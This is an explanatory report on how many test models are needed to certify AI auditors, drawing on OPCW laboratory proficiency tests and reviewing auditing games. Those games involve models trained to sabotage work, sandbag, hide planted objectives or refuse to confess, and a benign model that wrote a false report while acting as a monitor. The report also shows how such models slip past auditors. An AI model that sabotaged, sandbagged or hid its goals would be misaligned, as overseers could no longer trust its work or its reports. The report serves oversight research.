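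One reasonable argument against counting every inconclusive verdict as wrong is that some test models may give the auditor too little evidence, and a careful auditor should say so. Luby and Kadane propose using patterns across examiners to judge whether the examiner or the item is responsible. If two of eight examiners never reach a decision, the problem is probably those examiners, but if all eight are undecided about the same item, it is probably the item. This works for large forensic studies, but a trial of one auditor has no others to compare it with. *The Neglected Error* (2024) also warns that calling a case inconclusive instead of ruling out a match can make the false-negative rate look lower than it is.

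Under a treaty, an inconclusive verdict is probably best scored by what would happen after it in a real audit. If the model could go into use anyway, the verdict amounts to a clearance, so it is a miss on a defective model and correct on a clean one. If the agreement would block the model, the verdict amounts to an alarm. Until the two states settle this, the examiner can protect both sides by counting inconclusive verdicts as wrong on both kinds of model. Taylor and colleagues used a rule of this type, under which a credence of 70% fell between their two limits and failed whether the model was sandbagging or benign.

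### Why the mix must stay secret

Suppose an examiner tells the auditor that three of the five models are defective and two are clean, the same mix Treutlein and colleagues used. There are ten ways to choose three models out of five, so an auditor that picks three at random gets all five verdicts right one time in ten. If the auditor doesn't know the mix and tosses a coin for each model, it gets all five right one time in 32, or 3.1%. At 95% confidence, a perfect score therefore rules out coin-tossing but not random guessing by an auditor that knows the mix.

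Choosing the threshold after seeing the auditor's credences causes the same problem. If the credences are random numbers, the three defective models will have the three highest credences in one examination out of ten, and the examiner can then choose a threshold that perfectly separates the defective models from the clean ones.

With dozens of models, an auditor that only guesses has almost no chance of passing, even if it knows how many are defective. But knowing the number still helps an auditor with some skill. If it knows that 29 of 58 models are defective, it can rank them all by suspicion and flag the top 29. It never has to decide how much suspicion is enough, as it would in a real audit of a single model. The numbers of misses and false alarms will also be equal, because each defective model left out of the top 29 is replaced by a clean one. The results from the two groups are then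 no longer independent, so the calculation that allowed 35 models of each kind instead of 36 no longer applies.

Guyll and colleagues criticise earlier firearm studies for a similar flaw. Every cartridge case in those studies had a match in the set, so examiners only had to find the closest one. They also note that if every examiner receives the same mix, examiners can help one another by talking. Taylor and colleagues prohibited their auditing team from comparing the untrusted models with one another, to imitate an audit of one model. However, they used two sandbagging models and three benign ones in both the practice game and the final, and told the team its practice results in between. The team doesn't seem to have exploited the repeated mix, since it gave four of the five models a credence above 90% in the first phase of the final.

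An examiner can keep the mix of clean and defective models unpredictable by tossing a coin for each one. The auditor can then know the whole procedure without learning how many models are defective. The examiner needs some extra models, because the coin will rarely produce an even split. With 75 models, the chance of getting at least 29 of each kind is about 96%. If the examiner fixes the numbers instead, 58 models are enough.

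## Where should the pass mark be set?

After choosing the number of test models, an examiner must decide how many mistakes an auditor can make and still pass. Every pass mark carries two risks. A poor auditor can pass by luck, and the rival will then rely on its clearances. A good auditor can fail by bad luck, which may leave the two states without an auditor they both accept. Factory inspectors, who use the same mathematics to accept or reject batches of goods, call these the consumer's risk and the producer's risk.

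Both risks depend on the auditor's true miss rate, which the examiner doesn't know. But the examiner can calculate the chance of passing for every possible miss rate and plot the results on a graph, the operating characteristic curve. (The ROC curve has a similar name but shows one auditor at many thresholds.) If the rule allows up to c misses on n planted-defect models, an auditor with miss rate p passes with probability

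P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summing over i from 0 to c

This is the sum from the Clopper-Pearson bound, used here to find the probability for a given miss rate. The next table gives points on the curves for three rules, calculated from this formula.

| True miss rate | No misses in 29 | Up to 1 miss in 5 | Up to 3 misses in 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 2% | 56% | 99.6% | 93% |
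| 5% | 23% | 98% | 47% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 92% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 74% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 53% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | under 0.1% | 19% | under 0.1% |

An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the highest acceptable miss rate and then drop straight to zero. Real curves slope downwards, more gently when there are fewer test models.

### A strict rule and a lenient one

The 29-of-29 rule protects the rival well but often fails good auditors. An auditor that misses only 2% of defects fails 44% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a miss rate of about 0.18%, or one defect in 565. If the examination also requires 29 correct clearances on clean models, an auditor with a 2% rate for both kinds of mistake passes only 31% of the time.

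A failure under this rule is therefore weak evidence about the auditor. A state that would rather have no inspections could exploit this by proposing a very strict pass mark, appearing serious about verification, and then rejecting one auditor after another.

The lenient rule, which requires four detections out of five, is less demanding than it sounds. An auditor that misses half of all defects passes 19% of the time, and one that misses 30% passes more often than it fails. After four detections and one miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is 66%.

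If the pass mark were five detections out of five, the auditor that misses 30% of defects would still pass 17% of the time, and one that misses just 10% would fail 41% of the time. With five models, any pass mark that reduces one of these risks to a tolerable level leaves the other far too high.

### Limiting both risks

To control both risks, the two states must first agree on two miss rates, one low enough that they would want to certify the auditor and one high enough that the rival would want to reject it. Suppose they choose 2% and 10%. Suppose they also agree that an auditor with a 2% miss rate should pass at least 90% of the time, and one with a 10% miss rate at most 5% of the time.

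The combinations of models and misses that bound the miss rate at 10% already keep the 10% auditor's chance of passing below 5%. The 2% auditor's chance rises at each step:

| Models | Misses allowed | Chance that a 2% auditor passes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 88% |
| 76 | 3 | 93% |
| 89 | 4 | 97% |

The smallest plan that meets both requirements uses 76 models and allows three misses. It gives the rival the same protection as a trial of 29 models with no misses allowed, so the extra 47 models serve only to make the test fairer to good auditors. The audited state and the auditor may therefore have more reason than the rival to pay for the extra models.

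For auditors with miss rates between the two chosen rates, the result is still largely a matter of luck. An auditor that misses 5% of defects passes the 76-model examination 47% of the time. To pass such an auditor 90% of the time and still reject 95% of auditors that miss 10%, the states need about 240 models, with up to 16 misses allowed. The number of models needed grows quickly as the two rates get closer, so the states may want to consider whether either would act differently if it knew that an auditor's miss rate was 5% rather than 2%.

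Applying the same plan to false alarms adds 76 clean models to the trial. An auditor that errs on 2% of each kind of model would then pass both halves 87% of the time, slightly below the target. Using 89 models of each kind and allowing four mistakes on each raises this to 93%.

### What retakes do

The curves assume that each auditor takes the examination once. Retakes make a lucky pass more likely, just as publishing only the best result does. Three attempts raise a 5% chance of a lucky pass to 14%, and after 14 attempts a lucky pass is more likely than not.

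Retakes also help good auditors. An auditor with a 2% miss rate has a 56% chance of passing the 29-of-29 test at the first attempt and a 91% chance of passing within three. An examiner might therefore allow retakes to make up for a strict pass mark. But three attempts can use 87 models, and they give an auditor with a 10% miss rate a 13.5% chance of passing. A single examination of 76 models with three misses allowed is better on both counts, at 93% and 4.7%. (The retakes may still be cheaper on average, because more than half of the 2% auditors need only the first 29 models.)

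An examiner who allows three attempts has to make each one harder to keep the overall risk at 5%. With no misses allowed, each attempt needs 39 models instead of 29.

One argument for a full new attempt at the ordinary standard is that the auditor may have improved, for instance by hiring new staff or replacing its tools. But it could also pass the second time by luck, which is a good reason to ask for separate proof of improvement, as NASA's interim standard did.

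### How chemical weapons laboratories qualify

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already tests the proficiency of laboratories from rival states. Its inspectors can send the samples they collect to "designated" laboratories, which are run by member states and must all pass the same tests. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 of these in 24 countries, including China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

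The OPCW holds two of these tests a year. One laboratory prepares the samples by adding "spiking chemicals", such as the substances that nerve agents leave behind when they break down. Bekiroğlu Ataş, who heads a designated laboratory in Türkiye, writes in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* (2024) that each participant gets six samples, in two sets of three. Each set has a test sample, a blank of similar material without spiking chemicals, and a control containing chemicals added as a check. The blank serves the same purpose as a clean model. Often one or two of the spiking chemicals are missing from the databases that chemists use to identify substances.

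The laboratory has 15 calendar days to analyse the samples and report. OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) requires it to identify each chemical with at least two different techniques that agree, and to attach all the supporting data. It gets one point for each correct identification and loses one for each chemical it misses. If it reports any chemical that is not in the sample and could not form there, it fails the whole test.

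The OPCW (1997) set the grades in a separate decision:

| Grade | Result |
|---|---|
| A | Identifies every chemical |
| B | Identifies all but one |
| C | Identifies more than half |
| D | Misses more than it identifies |
| F | Fails, for example because of a false positive |

To gain designation, a laboratory must have taken at least three of the last five tests and have three As, or two As and a B, in its last three. Bekiroğlu Ataş points out that it can therefore miss only one chemical in three tests. It must also be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories, and keep taking a test every year. After any error, it must explain the cause and the remedy to the OPCW before it can take another test.

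These rules are stricter about false alarms than about misses. In the 57th test, whose results the OPCW (2025) published in August 2025, an Algerian laboratory correctly identified six of the seven chemicals, which would normally earn a B, but it received an F because it also reported one that wasn't there. The laboratory was on the list of designated laboratories in August 2024 but not in March 2026. Strictness about false alarms protects the inspected state from a false accusation. A rival that mainly fears missed defects in AI models might prefer rules that are stricter about misses, but the audited state would be unlikely to agree to them.

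The OPCW (2026) released the latest results, for the 58th test, in March. The test had seven spiking chemicals and 25 regular participants. Twelve participants received an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D, and none reported a false positive.

Most of the lost marks were for poor evidence. Between them, the 25 laboratories had 175 chances to identify a chemical. By a count of the published results, they named the right chemical 170 times, but the OPCW accepted the supporting data in only 147 of those cases. A Hungarian laboratory named all seven and got a D because none of its data were good enough. The group's miss rate is 3% if naming the chemical is enough and 16% if the laboratory must also prove it. An examiner of AI auditors must likewise decide how well a report has to describe a planted defect.

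The earlier 57th test shows how much a pass mark depends on the difficulty of the material. Only two of its 17 regular participants received an A. Eleven laboratories were regular participants in both tests, and nine of them got a better grade in the 58th, while none got a worse one. Some may have improved after correcting their mistakes, but much of the trouble in the 57th came from one chemical, which at least 11 of the 16 laboratories that reported in time failed to find. For an AI auditor, "no more than three misses in 76" is a fixed standard only if the examiner generates the defects in the same way each time.

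### What three good grades prove

The OPCW (2022) used six spiking chemicals in the 50th test, and recent tests have had seven or eight. The calculated upper bounds on the miss rate after three tests are as follows, assuming that the identifications are independent.

| Chemicals per test | Three As | Two As and a B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15% (18 of 18) | 24% (17 of 18) |
| 7 | 13% (21 of 21) | 21% (20 of 21) |

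These are much weaker than NASA's 10%. With seven chemicals per test, a laboratory that misses 10% of them would meet the three-test standard 36% of the time, if it reported no false positives. A laboratory can also keep entering until it has three good results in a row, so over five tests, that laboratory's chance of meeting the standard at some point rises to 59%.

Some laboratories have a better record than the minimum. Bekiroğlu Ataş reports that hers identified all seven chemicals in the 51st test, all seven in the 53rd, all eight in the 55th and all seven in the difficult 57th. That makes 29 out of 29, which would meet NASA's standard if the trials were independent and nobody had picked this laboratory for its good record.

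The OPCW doesn't add up results in this way. In its 1997 decision on grades, it explained that the scenarios, samples and number of chemicals vary too much between tests for a total score to be fair or meaningful. The independence of the results is also doubtful, because the tests reuse chemicals. Johnson and Norman (2017), in *A review of spiking chemicals used in the first 40 OPCW Proficiency Tests*, identified chemicals that had been used several times. More recently, the 56th, 57th and 58th tests had 22 spiking chemicals in total but only 17 different ones, and thiodiglycol, a breakdown product of mustard gas, accounted for four. A laboratory that can identify thiodiglycol once will probably identify it again, so the later successes add less information than the formula assumes. Counting each substance once raises the bound for a perfect record on all three tests from 13% to 16%.

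The bound on false positives is weaker still. A laboratory could wrongly report a practically unlimited number of chemicals, so it makes more sense to treat each report as one trial. Three reports without a false positive give an upper bound of 63% on the share of the laboratory's reports that contain one.

### What the scheme adds

A single examination with such loose bounds would be a poor basis for accusing a state of using chemical weapons. The OPCW also relies on other safeguards, of which annual retesting is the easiest to quantify. A poor laboratory may qualify by luck, and retakes give it more chances to do so, but it must then keep meeting the standard every year to stay designated. Suppose two laboratories have just qualified, one with a miss rate of 2% and the other with 10%. With seven chemicals per test and no false positives, the first has a 91% chance of still meeting the standard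 at each of its next three tests, and the second has a 31% chance.

OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024) lists one of the 30 designated laboratories as suspended in August 2024. By March 2026, four of 29 were suspended. A suspended laboratory keeps its designation but gets no real samples until its test results improve. One Japanese laboratory received As in the 51st to 53rd tests, but its next three results were two Cs and a B.

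Retesting is less regular than the rule alone suggests, because a laboratory can also earn an A by preparing the samples or evaluating other laboratories' results. Since 2016, under OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), satisfactory work on real samples can count as an A too. Finland's laboratory had three As on its latest record in March 2026, but one was for real work and one was for preparing the 57th test. At most one came from an ordinary test, and a perfect score on seven chemicals brings the bound down only to 35%. However, real work may be a better guide to performance than another test, and the OPCW accepts it only if it took at least as much effort.

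Accreditation considers more than the number of misses. Assessors check the laboratory's quality system, and the OPCW requires agreement between two techniques and sees the data behind every identification. These requirements make it harder to pass by guessing and let other chemists check a disputed result. They also help explain a miss. A laboratory whose equipment failed and one whose staff didn't recognise the chemical both lose a point, but they need different remedies. AI auditing has no equally settled methods for an assessor to check against, so accrediting an AI auditor has to depend more on its miss rate.

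The OPCW also sends real samples to more than one laboratory (two, in Bekiroğlu Ataş's outline of the procedure). If each misses 15% of chemicals and their misses are independent, both would miss a chemical only 2.3% of the time. Letting a finding by either laboratory raise the alarm would therefore catch more chemicals, but it would also make false alarms nearly twice as common. And two laboratories often miss the same thing. In the 56th test, 16 of the 23 laboratories that submitted results failed to report the same chemical (OPCW, 2025). Two laboratories chosen at random from those 23 would both have missed it 47% of the time. Designated laboratories are better than the average participant, but some of them were among the 16. Similarly, a second AI auditor would help most if it used different methods from the first.

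The OPCW includes controls containing known chemicals among the real samples it sends to laboratories, and it checks whether a laboratory identified those chemicals before awarding it an A. An examiner could test AI auditors the same way by including two unlabelled models in each real audit, one with a planted defect and one clean. If the auditor couldn't tell which models were tests, every audit would add two trials to its record under the conditions that matter to the rival.

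## What do the blind audits run so far show?

No team of AI auditors is known to have taken an examination with 29 planted-defect models and 29 clean ones. The blind audits run so far are a handful of research exercises called auditing games, in which a "red team" prepares the models and a "blue team" audits them without knowing the answers. Researchers ran these games mainly to try out auditing methods. In the three best-known games, no team judged more than five models at a time. The formulas still apply to five models, but they show that such a game can establish little.

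### Four teams, one defect

In Anthropic's hidden-objective game of March 2025, three of the four teams found the planted defect. That 75% is a share of teams and doesn't measure how often any one team would miss defects across many trials. Each team faced only one defect, and a single success puts the upper bound on a team's miss rate at 95%, which means only that the team probably doesn't miss more than 95% of defects.

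The three teams with access to the training data all succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 63% on the share of similar teams that would miss this particular defect. The fourth team had no access to the data and missed the defect. Counting all four teams as trials would give an upper bound of 75%, but the fourth result doesn't belong with the others because that team worked without the data.

More teams would not have improved the estimate of the miss rate. If one hidden defect in ten left a telling clue in the training data, and every competent team found those defects but no team found the rest, the true miss rate would be 90%. Yet one time in ten the red team would plant a findable defect, and every team would succeed, whether there were three or a hundred. Only testing more defects can rule out this possibility. The documents that listed the 52 errors were a clue of this kind in the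 training data for Anthropic's model.

The game shows that auditors can find a somewhat subtle defect in a model that has learned to hide it. It provides no evidence about false alarms because it included no clean model.

### Five correct verdicts out of five

For the overt-saboteur audit of January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent tested all five with the settings Anthropic uses before releasing a model, producing about 2,100 conversations from about 700 instructions. Samuel Bowman, a co-author who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the results and judged all five models correctly.

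Three detections out of three put the upper bound on the miss rate at 63%, and two correct clearances out of two put the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 78%. These figures assume that Bowman did not know how many saboteurs to expect. If he knew there were three, someone guessing would have had a one in ten chance of getting the same score, and the two bounds would no longer be separate pieces of evidence.

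Bowman and the agent achieved the perfect score together. On its own, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its report and average scores. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but left this out when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which had signs of other odd behaviour. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A rival that accepted the agent because of this result and then ran it without an experienced reader would be relying on an auditor that had missed two of the three saboteurs.

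The choice of benign models also affected the result. Both behaved worse than the Claude model that Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. According to Treutlein and colleagues, the agent would have succeeded on its own if the saboteurs had been compared with the commercial model.

On the other hand, the defects were easy to detect. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, and they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model to be much harder to catch if its sabotage looks like honest mistakes or if it behaves well whenever it notices a test. The 63% bound therefore applies only to overt saboteurs. A failure would have been more informative than the success, because an audit that can't catch a model making no effort to hide is unlikely to catch one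 that tries to.

### The sandbagging game

The UK AI Security Institute gave its auditors a much harder task in the game that Taylor and colleagues published in December 2025. In the final, a blue team of three or four people received two models that sandbagged and three that didn't. The rules required evidence that each label was right. A sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task once the red team unlocked its full ability, and a benign model could not score more than five points below the model it was made from.

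The blue team judged the same five models twice. In the first phase it could question the models and look inside them, but not train them. It caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and flagged all three benign models, so one verdict in five was correct. The only model it wrote that it was confident about deploying was the sandbagging model it had missed.

In the second phase, the team could also train the models, which can bring out ability that a model has been holding back. The team caught the sandbagging model it had missed in the first phase, but it lowered its credence that the other was sandbagging to 49% and so missed that one. It also cleared one of the three benign models, so two of its five verdicts were correct. The team ran out of time before it could train any model on the task where the sandbagging model it missed underperformed. Taylor and colleagues think this training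 would probably have exposed the model, but they warn that success with a method tried after the answers are known is weak evidence that the team could have won.

The calculations so far have used only upper bounds, but a lower bound is also useful when an auditor does badly. It is the smallest error rate at which a result at least this bad would happen 5% of the time. If an auditor raises n false alarms on n clean models, the lower bound q solves q^n = 0.05. In the first phase, the team raised three false alarms on three clean models, so the lower bound is 0.05^(1/3), or 36.8%, and the upper bound is 100%. This is evidence that the team's false-alarm rate under those conditions was above about 37%. In the second phase, two false alarms in three give a lower bound of 13.5% and an upper bound of 98.3%.

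For misses the result is nearly worthless in both phases. One miss in two is compatible with any miss rate from 2.5% to 97.5%.

Taylor and colleagues describe the team's verdicts as worse than chance. The score was below the average for guessing, but someone who tossed a coin for each model would get one or none of the five right 19% of the time, and two or fewer half of the time. The game therefore gives no good reason to believe that the team's methods are worse than guessing, and no reason to believe that they are better.

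The paper lists among its limitations that ten models and a single blue team are too few to estimate detection rates or give statistical guarantees. The other five models came from an easier practice game, in which the team also failed to catch one of two sandbagging models. The red team also chose each model by hand to defeat this blue team, whereas the binomial formulas require random draws from a larger supply. It gave two of the benign models harmless oddities, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning, to try to provoke false alarms. The 37% is therefore a lower bound for decoys of this sort, and an auditor that fails on decoys may do better with ordinary clean models.

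### Two larger games from autumn 2026

*AuditBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark of language models with hidden behaviours, points out that human auditors cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the solution. An AI auditor with no memory of earlier attempts can repeat it as often as the examiner likes, and Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used this in October in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training data predate the benchmark. They tested it on 14 of the benchmark's models, each with one planted quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and on two models without a quirk. In each trial, the auditor read a random selection of one model's answers to questions about itself, then either described a hidden quirk or concluded that there was none. The researchers varied the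 number of answers it read and ran up to 100 trials per model at each number.

In the harshest version of the test, the instructions barred the models from denying that they had a goal. With 20 answers, the auditor identified at least the topic of the planted quirk in 80% of draws. But with 50 answers, it also wrongly reported a quirk in 92% of draws for an unmodified Llama model and 82% for the other clean model. It usually described a goal of keeping users engaged, which the models had made up under these instructions. Under two gentler sets of instructions, the auditor wrongly reported a quirk in the unmodified Llama model in 51% and 47% of draws.

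The hundreds of draws show precisely how often this auditor is wrong about these two clean models, but they amount to only two trials for estimating its false-alarm rate across clean models in general. If the examiner takes the majority verdict on each model under the harshest instructions, the auditor raised false alarms on both, which gives a lower bound of 22% on that rate. The two models may not even count as two independent trials, because the researchers made one by training the other further.

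The auditor also wasn't always the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer in some draws. Prasanna and colleagues left those draws out or, where refusals were frequent, replaced Sonnet with a smaller Claude model. Leaving out refusals has the same effect as excluding inconclusive verdicts.

In November, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reported a game with far more human auditors. The auditors examined records of research projects instead of models, so the results are not direct evidence about finding defects in a model. The game is still worth including because its design avoids several faults of the earlier games.

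A single researcher carried out 10 AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated them with deliberate flaws that changed the main conclusion. This produced 10 benign records and 12 sabotaged ones. The 25 auditors used AI tools and received one record at a time, with its code, logs and final report. The organisers told them that each record independently had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, so nobody could work out a verdict by elimination. No auditor saw two records of the same experiment. They completed 104 audits in total.

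At a credence threshold of 54%, the auditors detected sabotage in 51% of audits of sabotaged records and raised a false alarm in 31% of audits of benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 30% increased detection to 82% and false alarms to 73%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.59. This is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged record ended with a higher credence than a randomly chosen audit of a benign one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect auditor 1. The 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 0.77, which includes 0.5, so even with 104 audits, the auditors may have been guessing. The interval is wide because Shenoy and colleagues allowed for the overlap between audits, which shared ten experiments and 25 auditors.

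Auditors were also better at reaching the right verdict than at explaining it. They had 155 chances to identify a planted flaw (most records had several) and fully identified it 27 times. If a detection required fully identifying at least one flaw, the detection rate would be at most 27 out of 55, or 49%, and lower if any auditor fully identified more than one flaw in the same record.

Shenoy and colleagues gave the same records to AI auditors, which could not run experiments. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.74 and 0.73 on the same measure. Both may well be better than the human auditors, but the intervals for the differences include zero.

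### Clean models that look guilty

False alarms occurred in nearly every game that could measure them, often partly because of the clean models' own behavior. In the saboteur audit, Bowman gave both benign models some chance of being saboteurs because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's commercial models. Most notably, one wrote a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Prasanna and colleagues' unmodified Llama model claimed a goal that nobody had given it.

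The same thing happened in TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting hidden triggers in AI models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says the programme's detectors often flagged clean models that were naturally vulnerable or had accidentally learned associations resembling a planted trigger. To deal with this, the researchers used statistical methods and extra tests to probe for such weaknesses.

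Clean test models should be as odd as the models the auditor will meet in practice, though this may be hard to judge for a secret military system. Choosing unusually well-behaved clean models would make the auditor look better than it is. A state's real models will have oddities, and an auditor that has only learned to tell odd models from normal ones will flag them even when they are clean.

### The results side by side

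The table gives the bounds for each audit. Each bound has 95% confidence when taken alone, so the range between a lower and an upper bound has at least 90% confidence. The calculation treats the models in each audit as independent random draws, an assumption that favors every audit.

| Audit | Defects found | Range for miss rate | False alarms | Range for false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, each winning team (Anthropic) | 1 of 1 | 0% to 95% | No clean models | None |
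| Overt saboteurs, person and agent (Treutlein and colleagues) | 3 of 3 | 0% to 63.2% | 0 of 2 | 0% to 77.6% |
| Overt saboteurs, agent alone (Treutlein and colleagues) | 1 of 3 | 13.5% to 98.3% | No separate count | None |
| Sandbagging, no training allowed (Taylor and colleagues) | 1 of 2 | 2.5% to 97.5% | 3 of 3 | 36.8% to 100% |
| Sandbagging, training allowed (Taylor and colleagues) | 1 of 2 | 2.5% to 97.5% | 2 of 3 | 13.5% to 98.3% |
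| Planted quirks, AI auditor (Prasanna and colleagues) | 80% of draws, 14 models | No simple bound | 2 of 2, by majority | 22.4% to 100% |
| Research records, human auditors (Shenoy and colleagues) | 51% of 55 audits, 12 records | No simple bound | 31% of 49 audits, 10 records | No simple bound |

The last two rows have gaps because the published averages combine many verdicts on the same few models or records, and the binomial formula needs independent trials.

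No audit in the table for which a bound can be calculated rules out an auditor that misses more than half of all defects. The lowest upper bound on a miss rate is 63.2%, for defects that nobody had tried to conceal. The ranges also overlap so much that auditors with the same miss rate could have produced both the perfect score in the saboteur audit and the one miss in two in the sandbagging game.

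### Why the results can't be added up

Combining the saboteur audit with the first phase of the sandbagging game would give a larger sample, with one miss in five defective models. The upper bound on the miss rate would then be 66%, slightly higher than the bound from the saboteur audit alone. That figure doesn't describe any actual auditor, since the two teams had different members and tools.

The defects differ as well, so a combined rate depends on how many of each kind the organisers included. If Anthropic trained ten more overt saboteurs and caught them all, the combined record would be one miss in 15 and the bound would fall from 66% to 28%, without anyone learning more about sandbagging. A developer could therefore get a good overall figure by repeating its easiest test.

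The audits also differ in what counts as a correct verdict. Anthropic's four teams had to explain the defect. Taylor and colleagues required a credence of at least 90% for a sandbagging model, while Shenoy and colleagues reported results at many thresholds. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), the blue team received pairs of models, one safe and one harmful, and used hints to decide which was which. A guesser would be right half the time. Choosing the wrong model is both a miss and a false alarm, so these results can't be split into separate counts of each. Results from the two phases of the sandbagging game can't be added together either, because both phases used the same five models.

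An examiner can combine results from several trials if the auditor, the conditions and the process that produces the defects stay the same, and if the scoring rule and the list of planned trials are fixed in advance. None of the published games was part of such a series. Their organisers also decided what to publish, and the public cannot know how many games went unreported.

Companies nevertheless draw conclusions from audits of this kind. Anthropic concluded that its Claude Mythos Preview model probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk of misalignment. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argued that neither current capability evaluations nor auditing games strongly support such claims. The bounds in the table support its argument about auditing games.

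After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and it has added tests for the behaviour concerned. This miss happened under real conditions, so it is more relevant than any miss in an auditing game. But it can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because misses that cause no incident stay hidden and nobody knows how many other defective models the same audits have cleared.

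## When do many test models count as only a few?

*AuditBench*, the benchmark that Prasanna and colleagues used, offers 56 downloadable models with planted defects, nearly twice the 29 that an auditor must find to bound its miss rate at 10%. But the binomial formula assumes independent trials drawn from one population, and these models are closely related. They all come from the same base model, and each planted behaviour appears in four of them. An auditor that can find a behaviour in one of the four will probably find it in the other three, so the extra detections add less evidence than independent trials would.

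### Fifty-six models from fourteen behaviours

The researchers started with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. This gave four training configurations for each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

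The auditor is an AI agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigates a model until it has written a fixed amount of text, then lists ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A second AI system reads the list and records a success if any of the ten is right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 audits per set.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses another AI model to write many fragments of text, which the audited model continues outside the usual chat format.

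This test is easier than one that requires a single verdict, because the agent gets ten guesses. Anyone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and be right 71% of the time without looking at the model. The agent didn't know the list, so its score is more meaningful than the same score from random guessing would be, but a rival could hardly act on ten accusations when perhaps one is true.

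The benchmark contains no clean models, and the agent can't answer "clean", so the results don't measure false alarms. This also matters for comparing the tools, because one tool alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. On clean models, such confessions could easily cause false alarms.

Researchers who need clean models have to supply their own. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a method that retrains a small part of a model and measures how readily a suspected behaviour emerges. They used a smaller version of the benchmark, built on Qwen3-14B, and kept only the seven models that clearly showed their planted behaviour in a preplanned check. The method distinguished all seven from the original Qwen3-14B. But because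 every comparison used the same clean model, the results reveal little about how often the method would wrongly flag other clean models.

### What related models have in common

A shared defect, training method or base model can make an auditor's results on two test models similar. With chat alone, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong in only 17 of 64. The 64 audits of each behaviour cover four models, and a gap this large suggests that the behaviour strongly affects the agent's chances of success.

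The training configuration also made a large difference. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest configuration and 22.2% for the hardest.

A shared training method can also introduce the same mistake into many models. When the researchers reviewed their first set of models, they found that some kept writing after finishing an answer and invented the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, and all but five of the 2,240 flagged transcripts came from models trained with one of the two methods against confession. The researchers traced the problem to an error in that method's training data, corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. An auditor who noticed this symptom during an examination could have used it alone to flag many of the 28 affected models.

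### The design effect

Statisticians call a group of related trials a cluster. Suppose each cluster has m trials, and any two results in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, knowing one result doesn't help predict the other, and if ρ is 1, the two results are always the same.

Let v be the variance of a single result. If the trials were independent, the total for a cluster would have a variance of mv. Correlation adds ρv for each ordered pair of trials, and there are m(m − 1) such pairs, so the variance becomes mv + m(m − 1)ρv. Dividing this by mv gives the design effect:

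design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. In the benchmark, each behaviour forms a cluster of four models. With a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so the 56 models count as about 29 independent ones.

Suppose an auditor finds the defect in all 56 models. The next table shows the results of the formula for flawless trials, using the unrounded effective sample size.

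| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 56 | 5.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 43 | 6.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 29 | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 22 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 14 | 19.3% |

The bound is about 5% if the models are independent and 19% if only the 14 behaviours are. The flawless result gives almost no information about which row applies, because estimating ρ requires seeing whether misses tend to occur in the same clusters, and this auditor has no misses. The examiner must take ρ from other evidence or assume the worst case. A rival has good reason to insist on 19% until someone shows that the correlation is lower.

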